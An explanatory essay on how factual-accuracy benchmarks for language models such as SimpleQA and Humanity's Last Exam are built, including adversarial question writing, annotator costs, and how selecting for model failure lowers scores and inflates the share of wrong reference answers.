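# Writing factual questions that defeat language models, and the cost of checking long answers

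## Why factual accuracy is tested with short questions

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of what it writes is false, but usually reads as fluently as the rest. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for both false outputs and answers that no evidence supports, so it covers a wrong birth date as well as a claim that nobody can trace to a source.

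Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often this happens and whether a new model does better than an older one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so the scores of different models can be compared. Tests of factual accuracy often use fact-seeking questions, which ask for a single piece of objective information such as a date, a name or a number.

OpenAI released a benchmark of this kind, SimpleQA, in October 2024. It has 4,326 questions and quickly became an industry standard, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Another asks on which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted (KVOS-TV). OpenAI paid annotators to write each question and a reference answer. A second annotator then answered every question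 without seeing the first one's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. To grade a model's reply, another language model receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last grade is for replies that neither give nor contradict the reference answer, such as "I don't know".

The questions are obscure on purpose. Two earlier sets, TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019), had become saturated, meaning that the leading models all scored close to the maximum. The small differences that remain on a saturated benchmark may be due more to chance or mistakes in the answer key than to the models. OpenAI therefore had its annotators write harder questions and keep only those that at least one OpenAI model had answered incorrectly. This worked, at least for a while. In the first results Wei and colleagues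 published, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, and o1-preview, the best model they tested, answered 42.7%.

Later benchmarks have kept the format, and they saturate too. The testing company Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from its own set of recall questions for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the revised set, answers 79% correctly.

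### Recall and search

A model can produce the name Michio Sugeno in two ways. It can recall the name entirely from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Or, if its developer has connected it to a search engine, it can look the name up and write a reply from the search results. Haas and colleagues call the ability to recall facts from parameters parametric factuality. SimpleQA mainly tests this ability, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reports scores for models without browsing.

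The same questions are nearly trivial for models that can use search. The Chinese developer DeepSeek lists a SimpleQA score of 97.1 for its model V3.2-Exp under tool use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models separately on recall and search. Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% of the recall questions right and 73.2% of the search questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on recall, with 63.2%, but thirteenth on search, with 63.9%.

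Neither comparison isolates what search adds. DeepSeek's figure and OpenAI's early ones come from the same questions but different models. Cheng and colleagues tested the same models on both abilities but with different questions, and chose search questions that were hard to answer from memory. Still, when one model ranks near the top of one list and near the bottom of the other, it seems safe to treat recall and search as two abilities, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one it measures.

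Recall is still worth testing despite scores like DeepSeek's, because a test with search is partly a test of the search engine. Cheng and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the search tool, so they had to give every model the same one, which a recall test doesn't require. Recall also matters because a model writing a long reply may draw many of its facts from memory without searching for each. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) mentions this use when explaining why direct recall is desirable.

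Their experiments also show that a wrong answer is easy to overinterpret. A model may fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) because it never stored the fact in training, or because it stored the fact but can't recall it from the question. To distinguish these cases, Calderon and colleagues tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, given the passage leading up to it, could either complete the passage or answer a question placed at the end. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage, two of them reversed so that the original subject became the answer.

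By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting models write out their reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly. The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so the share of stored facts is probably lower for more obscure material. Even so, a low SimpleQA score understates how much information a model contains, because it measures only how often the model produces a fact when asked in one particular way.

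### What short questions leave out

People mostly ask language models for explanations, summaries and advice rather than answers to quiz questions. The reply is often a long-form answer, a paragraph or more with many factual claims. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their benchmark leaves such answers out. They noted that models often write texts with dozens of claims, and that judging even one arbitrary claim can be difficult. They made measurement much more tractable by restricting the benchmark to short questions with a single answer, but they could not say whether a model that improves on short questions also improves on long answers. OpenAI called this an open research question in its announcement.

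Accuracy on short questions may not closely track accuracy in long answers. In a short test the examiner chooses the fact, and SimpleQA's questions were chosen because models tend to get them wrong. In a long answer the model has much more control over what to include. It can leave out an award it has no reliable information about, for example, which would make its long answers more accurate than its SimpleQA score suggests. But a long answer also contains many more statements, any of which could be wrong.

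So why not simply test long answers as well? The obstacle is the amount of checking, which becomes clear from counting what there is to check. Suppose someone asks a model who Michio Sugeno is, and it replies with a three-sentence biography (made up here for illustration):

> Michio Sugeno is a Japanese engineer born in Yokohama in 1940. He taught at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and introduced the Sugeno integral in his 1974 doctoral thesis. He and Tomohiro Takagi published a method of fuzzy modelling in 1985, and he received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

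| Reply | What someone must check | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer: "Michio Sugeno" | Does the name match the reference answer? | 1 |
| Biography, first sentence | Birthplace; birth year; nationality; profession | 4 |
| Biography, second sentence | Post in Tokyo; integral introduced in the thesis; year of the thesis | 3 |
| Biography, third sentence | Method published with Takagi; year of publication; award; year of the award | 4 |

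The biography contains eleven claims to check, though another reader might divide the sentences differently and count nine or thirteen. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being true, the whole text would be free of errors only about 57% of the time (0.95^11). A model can therefore be right about nearly every fact and still make a mistake in almost half of its biographies.

To check the short answer, the grader only has to compare two names, because an annotator already did the research on Sugeno when writing the question. SimpleQA's reference answer would also settle the last two claims of the biography, the award and its year, but the other nine have no stored answer, so somebody has to research them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators did this work on a set of long replies. They read the question and the full reply, inspected candidate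 evidence, labelled each claim, and recorded the web address and passage they relied on. One of the labels was for claims that the evidence didn't settle either way.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes factuality scores as proxies for truth, because short-answer scores reflect agreement with a reference answer and long-answer scores reflect consistency with whatever evidence the checker retrieved. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

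### What carries over to the next model

When a second model comes out, the grader can compare its reply to the award question with the same reference answer, Michio Sugeno. But its biography of Sugeno may leave out the thesis and include two sentences about his students. Some of the eleven verdicts on the first biography may carry over, since both models will probably give a birth year, but somebody has to read the new biography to find out which, and has to check its other claims from scratch. This work has to be repeated when the developer updates the first model, or when a tester merely rewords the instruction.

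In rough terms, testing *M* models on *Q* short questions requires *Q* reference answers, however large *M* is. Testing them on *Q* requests for long answers, with *C* claims in each reply, means checking up to *Q* × *M* × *C* claims.

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* documents the research organisation's own runs of the benchmark, which consists of 1,000 OpenAI questions that Haas and colleagues selected and cleaned in 2025. In August 2026, Epoch AI adopted a new instruction to discourage models from declining to answer. To choose the wording, its staff tried nine candidates, plus the question with no instruction, on twelve models and all 1,000 questions. That comes to about 120,000 replies, all of which can be graded against the same 1,000 reference answers.

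*MUCH* (2025), a multilingual collection of model output with a verdict on every claim, started from 34,100 claims in 6,400 samples, or a little over five per sample. At that rate, 120,000 long replies would need about 640,000 verdicts. Even for its far smaller set, *MUCH* used language models to supply the verdicts, on the grounds that human checking was too slow and costly.

Some of the work of checking longer answers can also be done in advance and reused. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had annotators list the facts that a good reply should contain, along with other relevant ones. Like a reference answer, such a list is reusable, because an automated judge can check any model's reply for the essential facts. But the list can't cover everything else a model might write. One question was about a locomotive in a Mexican railway museum, and its list had five facts, including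 that the locomotive entered service in 1949. The model's reply gave other dates, which the judge caught. But the reply also identified the locomotive as an EMD FT diesel-electric and placed the museum in Puebla, and the list had nothing on either point. To find out how well the judge detected contradictions, the researchers had people go through replies sentence by sentence.

The advantage of short questions grows with every model tested, but it does not last. Questions can become too easy, and a published question can end up with its reference answer in the training data of later models, which may then reproduce that answer from memory. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct. To guard against it, Cheng and colleagues published only half of their 2,104 recall questions and kept the rest private.

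## How people write questions that current models get wrong

Researchers call questions adversarial if, like SimpleQA's, they had to defeat a model, called the adversary model, to enter the benchmark. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of producing such questions. In model-in-the-loop writing, the writer sees the adversary model's reply to a draft and revises the draft until the model fails. In adversarial filtering, researchers run the adversary model on finished questions and remove those it answers correctly.

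Filtering takes little extra labour, and researchers can filter against five models almost as easily as against one. But if a model answers 90% of a collection correctly, filtering discards that 90%, along with the work that went into writing it. Filtering can also only select from questions people have already written, whereas an author who sees the model's replies while writing can come up with new kinds, because each reply gives some information about where the model is weak.

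### From draft to accepted question

The writing loop usually has five steps:

1. The author drafts a question and records the correct answer.
2. The adversary model answers the draft.
3. The author or a scoring program compares the model's answer with the recorded one.
4. If the model was right, the author revises the question or starts a new one.
5. If the model was wrong, other people check the question and its answer.

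An early version of this loop came from quiz competitions. In Quizbowl, which American schools and universities play, a moderator reads a paragraph of clues that get easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) gave experienced quiz writers an interface that showed a model's five best guesses as they typed and highlighted the words that had contributed most to the top guess. To find those words for the neural network among their models, the researchers estimated how far its confidence would fall without each word in the question.

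In one worked example, the answer is Johannes Brahms. The first draft of the question mentions that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed the composer some pieces, and the model names Brahms almost immediately. The question writer sees that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article, so the next draft replaces it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", and the model answers Chopin. The writer then adds a clue containing the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", which gives the answer away again. Putting the title into the original German defeats the model.

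Neither change makes much difference to someone who knows Brahms well. To test whether this held in general, Wallace and colleagues had quiz players answer sixty adversarial questions mixed with sixty from a national school championship. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance, and they interrupted earlier on the adversarial ones. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but lost 300–30 to a comparable team on adversarial ones.

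The third step, comparing the answers, can easily go wrong when a program does it. In *Beat the AI*, the annotator and the model both saw a passage from Wikipedia, and the answer had to be a stretch of text from it. A program scored the overlap as the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the annotator's answer and the share of the annotator's words that appear in the model's. The model won if the score was above 40%. This rule sensibly accepts "New York City" for "New York", which scores 80%.

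The threshold also lets some wrong answers count as correct. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe writing questions on a platform with the same threshold. They asked what a film producer was working on. The answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model gave only the title of the first film. Four of the seven words matched, for a score of about 73%, so the platform counted the answer as correct. They counted ten such cases in 100 questions.

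When the writers judge the replies themselves, they tend to err the other way, since they have an incentive to see failures. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues asked annotators to write questions about photographs and report when the model answered incorrectly. The annotators reported 33,074 incorrect answers. Two other people checked each one, with a third to break ties, and confirmed 28,522. About one in seven reports therefore involved a correct reply or a bad question.

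### Success rates, time and pay

Bartolo and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They paid annotators $2 per task to write up to five questions that beat the model. They ran the experiment with three models of increasing strength and collected 12,000 questions against each.

| Adversary model | Tries that beat the model | Mean time per task | Pay per hour at that speed |
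|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 552 seconds | $13.00 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 722 seconds | $10.00 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 686 seconds | $10.50 |

The whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents for each of the 36,000 questions. Annotators earned $2 for writing up to five questions, so the writing alone must have cost at least $14,400. The rest went on training and screening the annotators and on having other people try to answer some of the questions.

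The hourly figures come from dividing the fee by the mean time. Because the fee was flat, annotators who faced the two stronger models earned about a fifth less per hour for the same kind of work. Questions written against those models were also harder for people. The researchers counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other annotators gave the recorded answer. About 88% of the questions written against BiDAF passed, but only 83% of those written against RoBERTa did. Some of the rest were probably valid questions that all three non-experts missed.

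Finding questions that defeated the model was harder in the visual experiment. Sheng and colleagues report that an annotator needed about five tries and just under four minutes, on average, to find a question that the model answered incorrectly. Dividing their totals gives only 2.7 questions per confirmed success, so they may have counted tries differently for the average. Romero Diaz and colleagues, three linguists who wrote about their own work, were much slower. They spent almost 26 minutes on each success when one of them worked alone. In pairs they spent 46 minutes of combined working time, partly because they disagreed about which drafts would defeat the model.

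The models in these studies are no longer current. The tasks also differ from a recall test, because the model was given the passage or photograph and only had to interpret it correctly. We therefore can't use the success rates to estimate how often an annotator would defeat a current model with a question about an obscure award. They do show how much the annotator's work depends on the model being tested, even between models only a few years apart.

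### What has to fail

Factual benchmarks use quite different criteria for deciding that a question defeats a model. The table compares SimpleQA, two parts of the benchmark suite by Cheng and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam* and BrowseComp. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions for models that search the web, and *LakeQA* (2026) summarises how it was built.

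| Benchmark | Where the questions come from | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Annotators write them | At least one of four OpenAI models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academics and other experts submit them | Several leading models; on multiple-choice questions, they must do worse than chance on average |
| FACTS Parametric (recall) | Users' interests | All five open-weight models, without search |
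| FACTS Search, "Hard Tail" part | Human raters write them | Gemini 1.5 with search; later also Gemini 2.5 Flash without search |
| BrowseComp | Annotators build them around a known fact | Leading models, up to five simple searches, and another person for ten minutes |

SimpleQA's rule is much weaker than requiring all four models to fail. Suppose each model has a probability *p* of answering a draft incorrectly, independently of the others. The draft satisfies SimpleQA's rule with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^4, whereas all four models fail with probability *p*^4. For *p* = 0.3, the probabilities are 76% and 0.8%. An annotator would need 1.3 drafts on average to satisfy the weaker rule and more than 120 to satisfy the stronger one.

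Real models' errors are not independent. Most of the replies came from versions of GPT-4 with different release dates, which probably tended to miss the same facts. If they had always failed together, the two rules would have been equivalent. But GPT-4o answered more than a third of the questions correctly, although Wei and colleagues describe them as written to be hard for it, so the models can't have been that similar, or that consistent from one attempt to the next. That score is unsurprising if a question could be accepted even when three of the four models answered it correctly.

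Under this rule, a reply that the annotator marked as not attempted did not count as a failure. Read literally, the rule excludes any question that all four models decline to answer. SimpleQA therefore selects for questions that at least one model answers incorrectly, which isn't quite the same as selecting for facts that models lack.

Towards the end of the writing, OpenAI replaced one of the four GPT-4 models with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. If each GPT-4 version gets a draft question wrong 10% of the time and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong 60% of the time, the question has a 34% chance of entering the benchmark with four GPT-4 versions and a 71% chance with three of them and GPT-3.5, again assuming independence. Wei and colleagues wanted some questions of this kind so that the benchmark would give some signal on smaller models. GPT-4o-mini answered only 8.6%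 of the final set correctly, and with harder questions the small models' scores would have bunched even closer to zero.

Phan and colleagues set a stricter rule and needed many more attempts, logging over 70,000. They sent the roughly 13,000 questions that had defeated the models to reviewers with graduate degrees. Multiple-choice questions had a separate rule because a model can pick the right option by luck. The organisers also encouraged question writers to revise a question, for instance by changing the number of options, when a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Many of the accepted questions require calculation or proof, so this is a broader test than SimpleQA, but some are plainly factual. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

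For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues started instead with questions that reflect the interests of many users. Popular topics tend to be easy, so they took the least frequent topics from this pool and then applied adversarial filtering. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, supplied a provisional answer to each question. They kept a question if the search results included a Wikipedia page that supported the answer and if none of the five open-weight models gave the same answer from memory. Three people then verified each remaining question. The questions that passed include "Kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas) and one about who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.

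The adversaries were deliberately chosen from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leaderboard compares models that companies offer through their own services, and if one of those had been an adversary, its developer could have complained that the questions were picked to make its model look bad. SimpleQA is open to this objection because all its adversaries were OpenAI models, although Wei and colleagues found that Anthropic's models also did poorly on it.

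The Hard Tail questions combine writing in the loop with filtering. Human raters wrote questions that Gemini 1.5 could not answer even with search, and whose answers did not appear on the first page of search results. After other raters had checked the answers, the researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, which left 328 questions.

According to *LakeQA*, BrowseComp's annotators started from the answer and added conditions to the question until only that answer satisfied them all. They had to confirm that models such as GPT-4 and OpenAI's deep research agent, a system that carries out long series of web searches, failed on the question. They also had to try up to five simple searches of their own. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) also reports that another person must not be able to answer the question within ten minutes.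 If someone could, the annotator added more conditions.

### What writers do to win

The most direct tactic in a recall test is to ask about something few people have written about. SimpleQA includes questions about whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 and the day a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold. The facts are minor, but most appear on Wikipedia, which was a source for about four in five of the questions. Roughly a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people.

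Asking about dates and names is a poor way to defeat a model that has the text in front of it. Romero Diaz and colleagues found that their adversary model usually answered such questions correctly, even when several other names appeared in the same paragraph. The annotators in *Beat the AI* also moved away from dates, names and numbers. A date, such as the day an album was certified, is easy to find in a paragraph but hard to remember, because nothing else about the album implies it. Asking for dates can therefore be very effective when the model has to answer from memory.

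Paraphrase works best when the model relies on matching words. In an ordinary reading test that *Beat the AI* used for comparison, the passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question for 57% of questions. Among the questions written against BiDAF, the weakest of the three adversaries, the share was 8%. Replacing Pohl's name with a description of his job applies the same tactic to a model answering from memory.

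Writers can also make a question harder by adding steps, even if no single fact is obscure. One Hard Tail question asks how many solo studio albums a certain person had released before having the most followed Instagram account of 2017. The model has to identify the person, find the albums and count only the earlier ones. If it gets each of the three steps right 90% of the time, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for. GPT-4 identified the country correctly but answered "Russia" instead of naming the president.

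A question can also contain a false assumption, for example by asking who won an award that nobody received. In *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of program-generated questions, GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting scored between 54 and 97 on four groups of questions with valid premises, and between 37 and 85 on the corresponding groups with false ones. GPT-4.1 scored zero on two of the four false-premise groups. Such questions are hard to use in a benchmark like SimpleQA, because the right reply is to reject the question, and a stored name or date can't represent that.

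Writers also learn the weaknesses of the particular model they face. Questions that require a comparison made up 11% of a sample written against BiDAF, but 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa, probably because BiDAF was especially bad at them. Writers can also exploit the scoring program. Romero Diaz and colleagues noticed that the model they faced tended to give short answers, so they began asking for the "full location" of a story instead of its location. They considered many of their successful questions unnatural and doubted that these would help in real use.

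### How pay and prizes steer the writing

Writers who are paid whenever the model fails have no financial reason to care why it failed. They earn as much from an ambiguous question or a mistake in the recorded answer as from a question that exposes a real gap in the model's knowledge. Most projects therefore make the reward depend on someone else's approval. Bartolo and colleagues reviewed samples of each annotator's work by hand and discarded everything an annotator had written if fewer than 80% of their questions passed. Wallace and colleagues gave prizes for questions that they used in live matches, where human players had to be able to answer them.

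*Humanity's Last Exam* offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. These rewards attracted people with advanced degrees, who would be unlikely to write questions for 40 cents each. The prizes also gave contributors a reason to polish a few questions, since accepted questions outside the top 550 earned no money.

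Sung and colleagues went further and built the human standard into the score that decided the prizes. For each question *j* they calculated:

AdvScore_*j* = *μ_j* / (1 + *δ_j*) × (1 + *κ_j*)

Here *μ_j* is the estimated probability that a skilled person answers the question correctly minus the same probability for a skilled model. *δ_j* measures how much expert players' estimated chances of answering correctly differ, which may be a sign that the question is ambiguous, and *κ_j* measures how well the question separates strong players from weak ones. The paper's own question set averaged 0.17 for *μ_j*, 0.08 for *δ_j* and 0.93 for *κ_j*, which gave it a score of about 0.3.

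Under this formula an obscure date earns almost nothing, because few people know it and *μ_j* is therefore close to zero. SimpleQA's rule takes no account of whether an unaided person could answer. This probably explains part of the difference between the two sets: SimpleQA consists largely of minor facts, while the other set has more questions that need common sense or several steps. Even with the better incentive, the questions needed editing. Of the 399 that trivia experts submitted, 182 remained after an editor and the players removed the flawed ones. In a preliminary round with ordinary crowdworkers, Sung and colleagues had often received ambiguous questions, such as one about who led the final siege of Constantinople.

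### When models rarely fail

Writing questions that defeat a model takes longer when the model is stronger. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) repeated the reading experiment with a much stronger model, trained on adversarial questions. They paid all annotators the same basic rate, plus a bonus for each question that defeated the model and passed validation. Only 1.86% of the questions did both. At a median of about a minute per question, the researchers put the time per valid success at 4,863 seconds, or 81 minutes.

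This rate is not directly comparable with the 44% for RoBERTa. In the earlier study, annotators had to defeat the model, whereas here they could submit any question and give up the bonus, and validation was stricter. The incentive still had some effect, since annotators who wrote ordinary questions, with no adversary and no bonus, produced a valid failure only 0.63% of the time.

The researchers then gave annotators a second model, which suggested questions that they could accept, edit or ignore. In the most efficient version, this model had been trained on earlier adversarial questions, and the interface also suggested answers and prioritized questions on which the adversary did worst. With this version, the success rate rose to 9.46%, and the time per valid success fell to 668 seconds, about eleven minutes. But the annotator's job changes from thinking up questions to deciding which suggestions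 are sound, which gives the suggesting model considerable influence over what the benchmark contains.

Another response is to stop requiring models to fail. BrowseComp already set a time limit for people alongside its test against models, and the limit has held up better than the test. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the later model MiniMax M2.5 could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without any search, if one correct reply in four tries counted as a success. For its own 335 questions, *LiveBrowseComp* replaced the adversary model with two conditions. Every question must depend on a little-known fact from the 90 days before the set was built, and three people must each fail to solve it within 30 minutes of searching.

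To qualify, annotators attempted ten BrowseComp questions. They had to work for at least two hours before giving up and answer at least two correctly. They then received a recent event, such as an earthquake or a sports match, and wrote a question based on it whose answer did not appear in the first three pages of search results. Other people checked the evidence and looked for older pages that revealed the answer.

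All the models tested scored below 2% without search, although none of them had been used to select the questions. With search they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, while people needed about the same effort on both sets. Establishing that the questions are this hard takes a lot of work, however. If three people spend the full half hour on every question that is kept, the 335 questions require about 500 hours of unsuccessful searching, not counting the time spent on writing, checks and questions that turned out to be too easy. The 90-day condition also has to be renewed, because the facts will be in the training data of later models.

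## What selecting for model failure does to a benchmark

When OpenAI released SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly. Concluding that the model knows little, or that it knows 38% of facts like these, requires assuming that the questions are about as hard as ones written without a model to beat, and that the reference answers are right. Comparing GPT-4o with other models also requires that the questions aren't biased for or against any of them, and any general conclusion requires that the questions don't keep testing the same thing. Selecting questions because a model fails them weakens all of these assumptions, some much more than others.

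### Lower scores from the same model

Suppose annotators draft 300 questions. A model answers 100 of them correctly 95% of the time, another 100 half the time, and the last 100 only 5% of the time, so its expected accuracy is 50%. Researchers then have the model answer each question four times, independently, and keep only some of the questions. The chances of at least one failure and of four failures can be calculated in the same way as for SimpleQA's rule.

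| Chance of a correct answer | Drafts | Kept if at least one of four tries fails | Kept if all four tries fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 19 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| **Expected accuracy on a new try** | **50%** | **33%** | **8%** |

The rule in the third column resembles SimpleQA's but uses four copies of one model instead of four models. It lowers the expected score by 17 points, mainly by removing four-fifths of the easy questions, although the model itself is unchanged.

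Under the stricter rule, the model's score on the four tries used to select the questions is 0% by definition. On a fifth try it should get about 8%, partly because the set contains a few questions that it answers correctly half the time but happened to miss four times in a row. Most of the fall from 50% to 0% will persist because the remaining questions are harder, but the last 8 points come from bad luck and will disappear when anyone reruns the model.

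The final score alone is not enough to determine the model's accuracy on all the drafts. If the model had a 33% chance of answering each draft correctly, selection would discard some drafts at random, and expected accuracy would be 33% both before and after. But a score of 33% on the selected set is also compatible with 50% on the drafts, and with many other values. Researchers would have to test the model on the discarded drafts as well to find out which is right.

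Bartolo and colleagues measured the role of luck in their reading experiment. Each of their three adversary models had failed every question in the set written against it, so its exact-match score, the share of answers identical to the recorded one, was zero. They then retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. The new copies of BiDAF scored about 11% on average, those of RoBERTa 16% and those of BERT 19–20%. Since the data hadn't improved, these gains can't be progress, and they show that the annotators had partly been exploiting quirks of a single training run.

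The retrained copies still scored far below the 66–87% that the original models had scored on ordinary questions, so most of the difficulty was real, at least for models of that kind. The researchers suggested using several adversaries at once to reduce the dependence on one copy.

*Humanity's Last Exam* includes only questions that defeated leading models, yet some of those models later scored above zero on it. Phan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the models' answers and caution against reading small gains near zero as progress.

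### Wrong reference answers pass the test

When a benchmark keeps only questions that models fail, a question with a wrong reference answer almost always qualifies, because even the true answer is marked as a failure, while a sound question has to be hard to qualify.

Let *e* be the share of drafts with wrong reference answers and *f* the share of sound drafts that the model misses. If the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, the faulty share of the selected set is

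*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

With 1,000 drafts and *e* = 3%, there are 30 faulty questions and 970 sound ones. If the model gets 40% of the sound ones wrong, 388 of them stay in the set along with all 30 faulty ones, so about 7% of the set is faulty. If a stronger model gets only 5% of the sound ones wrong, about 49 of them stay in along with the same 30 faulty ones. The last column below assumes that reviewers then remove 80% of the faulty questions and no sound ones.

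| Sound drafts the model misses | Faulty share after selection | Faulty share after review |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 2% |
| 20% | 13% | 3% |
| 5% | 38% | 11% |
| 1% | 76% | 38% |

The annotators are equally careful in every row. The set gets worse only because the adversary improves, so a review that works well with a weak adversary may be inadequate with a strong one. The formula slightly overstates the share of wrong reference answers in the set, because some of them come from popular web pages that were also in the model's training data. The model's answer then matches the key, and the filter removes the question.

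There is good evidence that failures of strong models are a sign of bad labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven multiple-choice and preference benchmarks. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the same table of results. For each item, Land and Bikel compared two fits, one in which sufficiently able models always agree with the label and one in which they never do. They flagged the item if the second fitted better, since ability then seems to make a model less likely to agree with the label.

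Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. A much cruder method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, did nearly as well. Excluding items with no clear best answer, 91.5% of its top 200 were mislabelled. This method is roughly adversarial filtering against ten strong models, so such filtering would have kept mostly mislabelled items.

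These percentages may be too high, because GPT-5.4 decided which items were mislabelled after seeing the judgements of other strong models, and it may make the same errors as the models that disagreed with the key. As in the bottom rows of the table, the benchmarks also included many items that are easy for strong models, such as school mathematics.

SimpleQA is closer to the top row. The models used to select its questions answered many sound ones incorrectly, only one of the four models had to fail on each question, and a second annotator had to reach the same answer. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the finished set and found real problems with 2.8% of them.

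### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* had stronger adversaries and harder questions. Roughly 19% of the attempts defeated the models. If 3% of all attempts had wrong reference answers, those attempts would have made up about 16% of the successful ones, or 27% if the error rate was 5%. This calculation is rough because many attempts were revisions of the same question, but it shows how a modest error rate among submissions could have become a serious one before review.

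The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, expected errors. Scale AI paid people to report major faults in an early version, through a bounty programme that closed in March 2025. In July, FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions with Crow, its literature-search agent, and with independent experts. Peer-reviewed work contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

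According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the auditors attributed the high error rate to reviewers spending only a few minutes on each question and not having to check its accuracy in full. That is very little time for a question that may take a specialist hours, especially when selecting for model failure has already raised the share of faulty questions.

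Phan and colleagues responded with lower figures. In their audits, reviewers with relevant training solved samples of questions in full and discussed any disagreement with the organisers and the question's author. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. The figure was 18% for a subset in biology, chemistry and health, of the kind FutureHouse had examined, and 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's therefore comes from the standard of proof. They also argue that some questions rest on hands-on research experience that an outsider can't easily find in the literature.

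A published paper that contradicts an answer may be wrong or describe slightly different conditions. But if the only support for an answer is its author's experience, nobody else can tell whether a model that disagrees has made a mistake. Even the organisers' figure of 15% is about five times the error rate estimated for SimpleQA.

The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions and checks each item's question, final answer and written explanation separately. Outside experts judged all three parts, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts then accepted 668 items without changes. For items that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and internal experts settled on a final version, producing 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because nobody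 available had the necessary expertise or because the experts disagreed.

Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so it would be wrong to conclude that only 668 of the 2,500 answers were right. The effect on the scores is more informative. The researchers ran each model five times on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections. They also reported separate results for the questions whose wording or answer had changed.

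| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
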